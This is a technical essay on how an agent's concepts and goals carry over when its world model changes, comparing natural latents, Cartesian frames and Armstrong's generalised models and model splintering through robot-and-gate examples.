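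A factor of 96 is too large to be useful for the coin. The exact bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. A constant has a total error of only 3.38 bits, and the ten bands have 0.63 + 0.44 + 0.44 = 1.51 bits. However, the theorem also implies that the deterministic errors shrink to zero as the stochastic errors do.

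### One agent before and after a change

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check whether a concept is likely to survive in theories nobody has thought of yet. One can apply the same idea to a single agent by treating its old model as Alice and its new one as Bob. They don't work out this case, so the analysis below is based on their theorem.

Suppose the new model has different latents but gives X₁ and X₂ the same probabilities as before, and its latents mediate between them. If the old latent was natural, a function g computes it from the new latents. An agent with a utility function U over the old latent can then value a new state z at U(g(z)). For example, if the robot replaces colour with weight in its model of the gate, its goal of collecting red crates becomes a goal of collecting crates under 20 kilograms. Unlike de Blanc's map, g gives every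 new state a single value of the old latent, and the agent can check that its latent is natural before it knows what the new model will be.

In the warehouse without a gate, nothing the robot observes depends on colour, so colour isn't redundant and the theorem guarantees nothing. De Blanc's method also fails in this case.

The theorem also does not determine whether the agent should assign equal value to everything that g groups together. If "carbon" was a natural latent for two kinds of chemical measurement, and nuclear physics makes the same predictions as the old model for both, then g classifies carbon-14 by its chemistry. Those measurements do not include radioactive decay. Once the agent adds decay to the data, the old and new models make different predictions, and the theorem no longer applies.

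For the same reason, the theorem doesn't directly cover a world that others have altered. Every attempt succeeded before the gate appeared, but half the crates failed afterwards, so the two models disagree about the observations. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives the example of a field of tulips and sunflowers, in which either the height or the colour of a flower reveals its species. If somebody painted all the tulips blue, the model would have to change, because the latent was natural only for the original data.

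A new sensor causes a different mismatch, because the old model gives no probabilities for its readings. Wentworth and Lorell allow Alice and Bob to disagree about other observations, so the theorem can still apply to the old readings if the new sensor doesn't change them. A robot that adds a colour sensor and keeps its position sensor might meet this condition. If it replaces the position sensor with the colour sensor, the two models have no readings in common.

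*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that a slight difference between two agents' predictions can stop one agent's natural latent from being natural for the other. Suppose Alice thinks that two files of a million random bits each are independent, while Bob allows a one in a thousand chance that one is a copy of the other. Their predictions differ by less than 0.002 bits, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Bob's distribution from Alice's. A constant is an exact natural latent for Alice, but it has a mediation error of about 1,000 bits for Bob, because under his distribution the files share about that much information on average. So an agent that has revised its predictions only slightly can't assume that its old natural latents are still natural.

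The theorem shows that g exists but not how to find it. A review of the earlier post notes that an agent with plenty of computing power might drop the concept "tree" in favour of a complete catalogue of kinds of tree. The catalogue still determines what is a tree, but the agent may have to do some computation to work it out. In the worst case, g is impractical to compute. If Bob's latent were an encrypted record of the first 500 tosses, it would determine whether most of them were heads, but Alice would need the key to find out.

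## Representing both kinds of change in one framework

Two more general frameworks, Cartesian frames and generalised models, can describe both changes to the world and changes to the agent's sensors, which the natural latents theorem doesn't directly cover. Cartesian frames separate what an agent can choose from everything else, so a change can occur on either side. The generalised models framework relates any two models by their features and probabilities.

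### The agent's choices and everything else

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of choices open to the agent, and E is the set of ways the environment can be. The function · takes one element of each and returns a world from a set W. A finite frame is a table with the agent's choices as rows, the environments as columns and worlds as entries. The environment can include what other agents do.

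Suppose a robot can go to a gate or stay where it is, and the gate is open or closed:

| | Gate open | Gate closed |
|---|---|---|
| Go | went, open | went, closed |
| Stay | stayed, open | stayed, closed |

Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) treats the line between agent and environment as one of many ways to divide up the same worlds, rather than as a basic fact about them. The name "Cartesian" refers to a sharp line of this kind, like the one in Alexei's video game.

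A frame has no probabilities, and it describes what the agent could do rather than what it will or should do. The agent can ensure a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside the set, and prevent it if some row lies entirely outside. An agent that can do both controls the set. The robot controls whether it goes, but not whether the gate is open.

### Dropping rows and dropping columns

Two operations make a frame smaller. Commit keeps only a set of rows B, which gives (B, E, ·), and Assume keeps only a set of columns F, which gives (A, F, ·). Garrabrant and colleagues describe Commit as the agent's commitment to choose from B, and Assume as the assumption that the environment is in F.

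One can read Commit as self-modification, as when the robot deletes its program for going, and Assume as an external event, as when another agent closes the gate for good. Garrabrant and colleagues don't offer the operations as a theory of ontology change, but the mathematics gives this reading some support. Swapping a frame's rows and columns produces its "dual" frame, which shows the same situation from the environment's side, and Assume in a frame is Commit in its dual. If a gatekeeper commits to keeping the gate closed, the robot's table loses a column.

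The interpretation doesn't fit every case. If somebody steals the robot's wheels, an external event removes a row. Commit is also an operation the modeller performs on the table, not a row the agent can choose. In the models of policy modification, by contrast, an action includes the choice of the next policy. To represent a robot that decides whether to delete its program, the modeller would need a larger table that includes this decision.

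### The same change in a coarser description

To coarsen a frame, one applies a function from the detailed worlds to coarser ones and replaces every entry. If all that matters is whether the robot gets through the gate, the table becomes:

| | Gate open | Gate closed |
|---|---|---|
| Go | arrives | does not arrive |
| Stay | does not arrive | does not arrive |

Now another agent closes the gate permanently, and only the right-hand column remains. Both rows contain "does not arrive" in the coarse description, but they still differ in the fine description because the robot goes in one row and stays in the other.

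Garrabrant and colleagues count identical rows as one choice and identical columns as one environment. They call two frames biextensionally equivalent if the frames match, apart from the names of rows and columns, once one has deleted all duplicates. Here is the size of the robot's table after each possible change, without duplicates:

| Change | Fine description | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|
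| Commit to going | 1 row, 2 columns | 1 row, 2 columns |
| Commit to staying | 1 row, 2 columns | 1 row, 1 column |
| Assume the gate is open | 2 rows, 1 column | 2 rows, 1 column |
| Assume the gate is closed | 2 rows, 1 column | 1 row, 1 column |

A commitment to stay and a closed gate lead to the same coarse frame, whose only entry is "does not arrive". That frame alone doesn't show whether the robot gave up the option or somebody took it away. The fine frames differ, since the robot stays in every world of one and the gate is closed in every world of the other. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020), a later post in Garrabrant's series, proves that in general, frames that are equivalent in a fine description are also equivalent in a coarser one, but the converse does not always hold.

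Whether the lost distinction matters depends on the goal. Once the gate is closed, a robot whose only goal is to arrive can ignore the difference between going and staying, but a robot that must also conserve a weak battery can't. Garrabrant and colleagues relate this to a question from the statistician Leonard Savage, who asked what guarantees that the best act in a simplified description is also the best in a more detailed one. Frames let us compare the two descriptions, but they don't guarantee that the same act is best in both.

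Going back from coarse to fine is harder, because "does not arrive" covers three detailed worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues let the environment choose which detailed world each coarse one stands for. There are three ways to choose, so the two columns become six. In one of them, the robot goes to a closed gate and the resulting world is "stayed, open". The new table therefore includes cases that the original detailed table excluded. Coarsening it again gives back the coarse table, apart from duplicate columns, but the coarse table does not determine the right way to split a world. Reverse Bayesianism likewise does not determine how to divide an old probability.

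### New roads and new sensors

An agent that gains an option gets a new row. In an example from *Cartesian Frames*, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway, then discovers a country road. The entries show how much she likes each outcome:

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road (new) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If she committed not to take the country road, the new table would turn back into the old one, so her discovery has the opposite effect of that commitment. The table would have changed in the same way as it did with her discovery if somebody had just built the road, or if she had bought a car that could handle it.

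A morphism relates two frames. It consists of a function g from the first frame's rows to the second's, and a function h from the second frame's columns back to the first's. They must satisfy

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f

for every row a of the first frame and every column f of the second, where ⋆ is the second frame's function. In other words, whatever the first agent could bring about in environment h(f), the second can bring about in f. For the driver, g and h simply match rows and columns with the same names.

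*Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* (2020) proves that a morphism exists exactly when the first frame can be turned into the second by dropping columns and then adding rows, ignoring duplicates. Morphisms therefore point towards agents with fewer obstacles or more options. When a new obstacle adds a column that matches no old column, any morphism between the old and new frames usually runs from the new frame to the old one.

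A new option can make up for a new obstacle. Suppose there used to be no gate, so the robot arrived whenever it went. Then somebody installs a gate that may be closed, and the robot learns to climb over it. In the coarse description, there is a morphism from the old frame to the new one, in which g sends "go" to "climb" and "stay" to "stay", because the robot can still choose whether to arrive. This morphism doesn't exist in a fine description that distinguishes climbing from walking.

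New sensors also add rows. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella. It has two rows, carrying the umbrella or not, if it can't see the weather. Being able to see the weather adds two more, carrying the umbrella only in rain or only in sunshine. The agent can observe an event if, for any two rows, there is a row that gives the same worlds as the first when the event holds and the same worlds as the second when it doesn't.

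If the robot gets a sensor for the gate, its fine table likewise grows from two rows to four. Its coarse table doesn't grow, because in that table "go only if the gate is open" has the same entries as "go", and "go only if the gate is closed" has the same entries as "stay".

What an agent can observe can thus depend on the level of description, and *Functors and Coarse Worlds* gives a more surprising example. A computer receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. It can work out the answer, which makes it hot, or give a fixed answer and stay cool. If the worlds leave out heat, the computer can observe whether the number is prime, because it can make its answer depend on that. If the worlds also include its temperature, it can't, because no strategy stays cool while answering "prime" for primes and "not prime" for other numbers. Including temperature therefore reduces what the computer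 can observe, although neither the computer nor its surroundings have changed.

### Agents as parts of other agents

Suppose a company owns both the robot and the gate. Its frame has a single column and four rows, one for each combination of the robot's movement and the gate's position. Moving the choice about the gate from the rows to the columns gives the robot's frame. Garrabrant and colleagues call the robot a multiplicative subagent of the company, because each of the company's choices combines a choice for the robot with one for the gate. An agent that has lost some rows is an additive subagent of the agent it used to be. In both cases the larger agent is called the superagent.

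An agent can therefore modify itself by moving the line between itself and its environment. If the robot takes over the gate's controls, columns turn into rows, and it gains options while the set of worlds stays the same. If it hands a decision to another machine, rows turn into columns. But it can't control the gate and still observe it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* proves that no event is both controllable and observable in a frame with at least one column. Before the takeover, a robot with a sensor could make its movement depend on the gate's position, but afterwards it chooses that position itself.

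Every subagent results from a commitment followed by a division of the agent into parts. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* uses the example of children deciding whether to play baseball or football. When they choose football, the group loses the rows for baseball, and Alice then becomes one member of the football team. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* argues that an agent after a commitment and a member of a team are special cases of one concept, partly because one simple definition covers both. This is convenient mathematically, but the term "subagent" therefore doesn't distinguish an agent's later self from one of its components.

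### Time and logical uncertainty

A frame doesn't specify when anything happens. One row can stand for a single movement or a plan for a whole year. Garrabrant's series ends with a way to add time, which groups two histories together at a given moment if they agree up to then. As these groups get smaller over time, the agent controls no more than it did before and can make its choices depend on at least as much.

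This treatment of time suits an agent that carries out a plan, but not one that gains an unforeseen ability. If the robot learns to climb in March, the table for the whole year must already contain the row "learn to climb in March, then climb". In the model, the robot can therefore control from the start everything that climbing lets it control. To represent a real gain in control, the modeller has to replace the table with a larger one. Garrabrant regards this treatment as only a beginning.

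He also calls logical uncertainty a major open problem for the framework. Suppose a gate opens only if the billionth digit of π is even. A robot that hasn't calculated the digit needs columns for both "even" and "odd", but one of them contains no possible world. Frames start from a set of possible worlds, so they have no obvious place for impossible cases that the agent can't yet rule out.

### Features, environments and probabilities

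Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* starts from the transition between two models, such as the move from Aristotle's physics to Newton's, and later moves to relativity and quantum mechanics. He wants a format that makes it easy to write down any of these models and understand what changes between them.

A generalised model has three parts:

- **Features, F.** Each has a name and a set of possible values. "Temperature", for example, can be any positive number.
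- **Environments, E.** These are the combinations of values to which the model applies, and not the columns of a frame.
- **Probabilities, Q.** This distribution over the environments may be incomplete, and it needn't add up to one.

Armstrong lets a feature have no value or several, so a world is any set of feature values. The robot's movement and the gate's position have two values each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 worlds, but only four give each feature exactly one value. A later version, *Generalised models* (2021), drops E because Q can be zero wherever the model doesn't apply.

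To connect two models, one links environments in the first to environments in the second. Let r(X) be everything that has a link to something in the set X, and r⁻¹(Y) the same in the opposite direction. The links are a morphism if, for every set X in the first model and every set Y in the second,

Q₀(X) ≤ Q₁(r(X)) and Q₁(Y) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(Y))

Intuitively, probability is conserved along the links. If a person assigns probability 0.6 to "fresh milk" and then splits it into organic and other fresh milk, the condition requires the probabilities of the two parts to add up to 0.6. Karni and Vierø derived this rule for refinement.

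The same condition is too strict for expansion. If she adds oat drink with a positive probability, the second inequality requires that probability to be at most zero, because oat drink has no link to the old model. Ordinary conditioning also fails the condition. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.75 to the gate being open, then learns that it is open. The closed gate had probability 0.25 and now has no link to anything, so the first inequality would require 0.25 ≤ 0. Armstrong's slides nevertheless list adding worlds and Bayesian updating among the simple examples of morphisms.

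He later allowed imperfect morphisms, which meet weaker conditions, and defined a distance for them. This distance is roughly the smallest total change to the two models' probabilities that would make the strict condition hold. When the robot learns the gate is open, the distance is 0.25, the probability the robot ruled out.

Even a perfect morphism can leave the relation between two ontologies undetermined. Suppose the filmgoer replaces "thriller" and "comedy" with "suitable" and "unsuitable", and gives each of the four categories probability 0.5. If both genres are linked to both new categories, the condition holds, but the links don't specify what share of each genre is suitable. It could be half of thrillers and half of comedies, or a tenth of thrillers and nine tenths of comedies.

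### When a goal splinters

Armstrong, who is mainly interested in goals, says that a new model refines an old one if each old environment corresponds to one or more new ones and the new model is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy. The new model may also cover environments that the old one left out, so this sense of "refinement" includes some expansions. His example is the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas in the same way for all gases. The van der Waals equation adds the volume that the molecules themselves occupy, so it can treat oxygen and nitrogen differently. Ignoring this extra feature gives back the old model.

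Model splintering occurs when such a change leaves an old concept or goal without a clear meaning. The new model splinters a reward function if two natural extensions of that function to the new model give clearly different rewards somewhere. An extension is natural if it gives roughly the same reward as before wherever the old model applied and is simple to define in terms of the new features.

The standard example uses two invented kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night and contain palladium. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that glow and contain vanadium. An agent that knows only about colour and texture gets one point for each red object. It then learns about the other features and comes across a dark red egg that is furry and contains vanadium. With three rubes and two bleggs already there, the possible extensions give these rewards:

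| What the agent counts | Before the odd object | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Red objects | 3 | 4 |
| Dark objects | 3 | 4 |
| Smooth objects | 3 | 3 |
| Cubes | 3 | 3 |
| Objects that contain palladium | 3 | 3 |
| The average of all five | 3 | 3.4 |

New features alone didn't splinter the goal, because all six rules agreed as long as every object was a typical rube or blegg. Similarly, if every red crate in a warehouse were light, a robot that collects red crates wouldn't have to choose between going by color and going by weight until a heavy red crate arrived.

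The definition has to require simple rules. Otherwise, "count red objects, except for this one" would also be an extension, and one more ordinary rube would be enough to splinter the goal. But the definition doesn't specify how simple a rule must be or how much disagreement counts, so splintering is a matter of degree, and whether a goal has splintered can depend on how one describes the features.

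The agent's final goal can also depend on whether it updates the goal step by step or compares its final model directly with its training. Suppose an agent trains only on red cubes and blue eggs, and its model contains only colour. If it first moves to a world where colour and shape vary independently, it goes on counting red objects, even after it learns about shape. If it compares the final model directly with its training, it finds that the reward might have been for red objects or for cubes. Armstrong therefore recommends checking for splintering against the training model rather than the latest version of the goal. He suggests that an agent ask people for guidance or act more cautiously when it finds several natural extensions of its goal.

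In a discussion of this proposal, one reader distinguished two causes of splintering. In the first, the learner's features stay the same but the world changes in a way its training didn't cover, as when an image classifier trained on black cats and white dogs is shown a white cat. In the second, the learner itself adds a feature. Armstrong asked why the distinction matters, since the same remedies might work for both. The reader agreed that they might once the problem has occurred, but argued that prevention differs. Preventing the first would mean trying to control the environment or detect when it changes, while preventing the second would mean restricting how the learner may update its model. This is a good reason to record the cause, which the definition of splintering leaves out.

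### From tables to generalised models

Armstrong also translates Cartesian frames into his own format. He treats the agent's choice, the state of the environment and the resulting world as three features. Q is positive for a combination of the three if the choice and the environment lead to that world, and zero otherwise. In the robot's table, four of the 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations have positive probability.

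Many generalised models correspond to the same frame, because they include probabilities that the frame leaves out. The robot's table is the same whether the robot thinks the gate is open with probability 0.5 or 0.9. But generalised models treat the agent's choice as one more uncertain feature, so only its name marks it as something the agent is free to decide.

Armstrong presents the translation as also covering the morphisms between frames, but the driver's new road is a counterexample. The country road has no link to the old table, so his condition on morphisms requires it to have probability zero. This contradicts his rule for translating frames, which requires a positive probability for the world the road leads to. His weaker conditions on imperfect morphisms allow new rows but not the loss of a column, so he has to treat that loss as a separate kind of relation. The translation therefore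 works for the tables, but not for the changes that Commit and Assume describe.

### Problems with the morphisms

A category theorist who examined generalised models in 2022 concluded that their morphisms are too poorly defined to support further theory. One objection is that the models use probabilities but a link either exists or doesn't, so it can't express that two features are compatible but rarely occur together. The critic suggested replacing the links with a joint probability distribution over the features of both models, from which one could recover each model's own probabilities. In the filmgoer's case, this distribution would include the missing information, which is the share of thrillers that are suitable. The approach wouldn't always work, because one can't always recover such probabilities from an incomplete distribution.

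The critic also found that none of the conditions on imperfect morphisms captured the desired relation between a model and its updated version. It is hard to say which environments are compatible when the two models disagree about the world. Some conditions also refer to the probabilities of single environments, which are usually zero if a feature such as temperature varies continuously. But the critic approved of Q storing a model's predictions rather than its equations, so that two sets of equations with the same predictions count as the same model.

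Armstrong similarly thinks that his format can express a wide range of models and handles changes in the environments well. But he says that the category theory makes little use of features and doesn't cover improvements to Q, and that as a result the transitions between models aren't easy to understand. These weaknesses are serious because he describes most changes of model as a refinement followed by an improvement. Splintering also depends on features, so the part of his work that deals with goals lies largely outside the category.

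### What each framework can state

| | Cartesian frames | Generalised models |
|---|---|---|
| New possibilities | New rows or columns | New environments, which the strict condition allows only with probability zero |
| Split possibilities | A function from fine worlds to coarse ones, with no unique way back | Links from one environment to several, whose probabilities add up to the old one |
| Changed options | Rows that appear or disappear | Nothing specific, unless choices are features |
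| Changed goals | Different numbers as entries | Extensions of a reward function, and a test for whether they agree |
| Cause of the change | Rows or columns, if one reads them that way | Not represented |

Garrabrant and colleagues mention adding utilities and probabilities to their framework as future work, but a frame can already represent goals if its entries are utilities, as in the driver's table. A new goal then changes the entries. Neither frames nor generalised models determine how an old goal should apply to a new world, but generalised models can show that more than one answer is reasonable.

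In both frameworks, as in Schipper's discovery games, the modeller has to supply the new row, column or feature. Frames are better suited to an agent whose abilities change, and generalised models to one whose concepts change.

A modeller can also represent the cause in a generalised model by adding a feature such as "who closed the gate", with the values "the robot", "another agent" and "nobody". The robot could then assign probabilities to these values and use them to decide whether to repair itself or talk to the gatekeeper. To do this, it must have that feature in its ontology before the gate closes, or acquire it afterwards through another change of the same kind.
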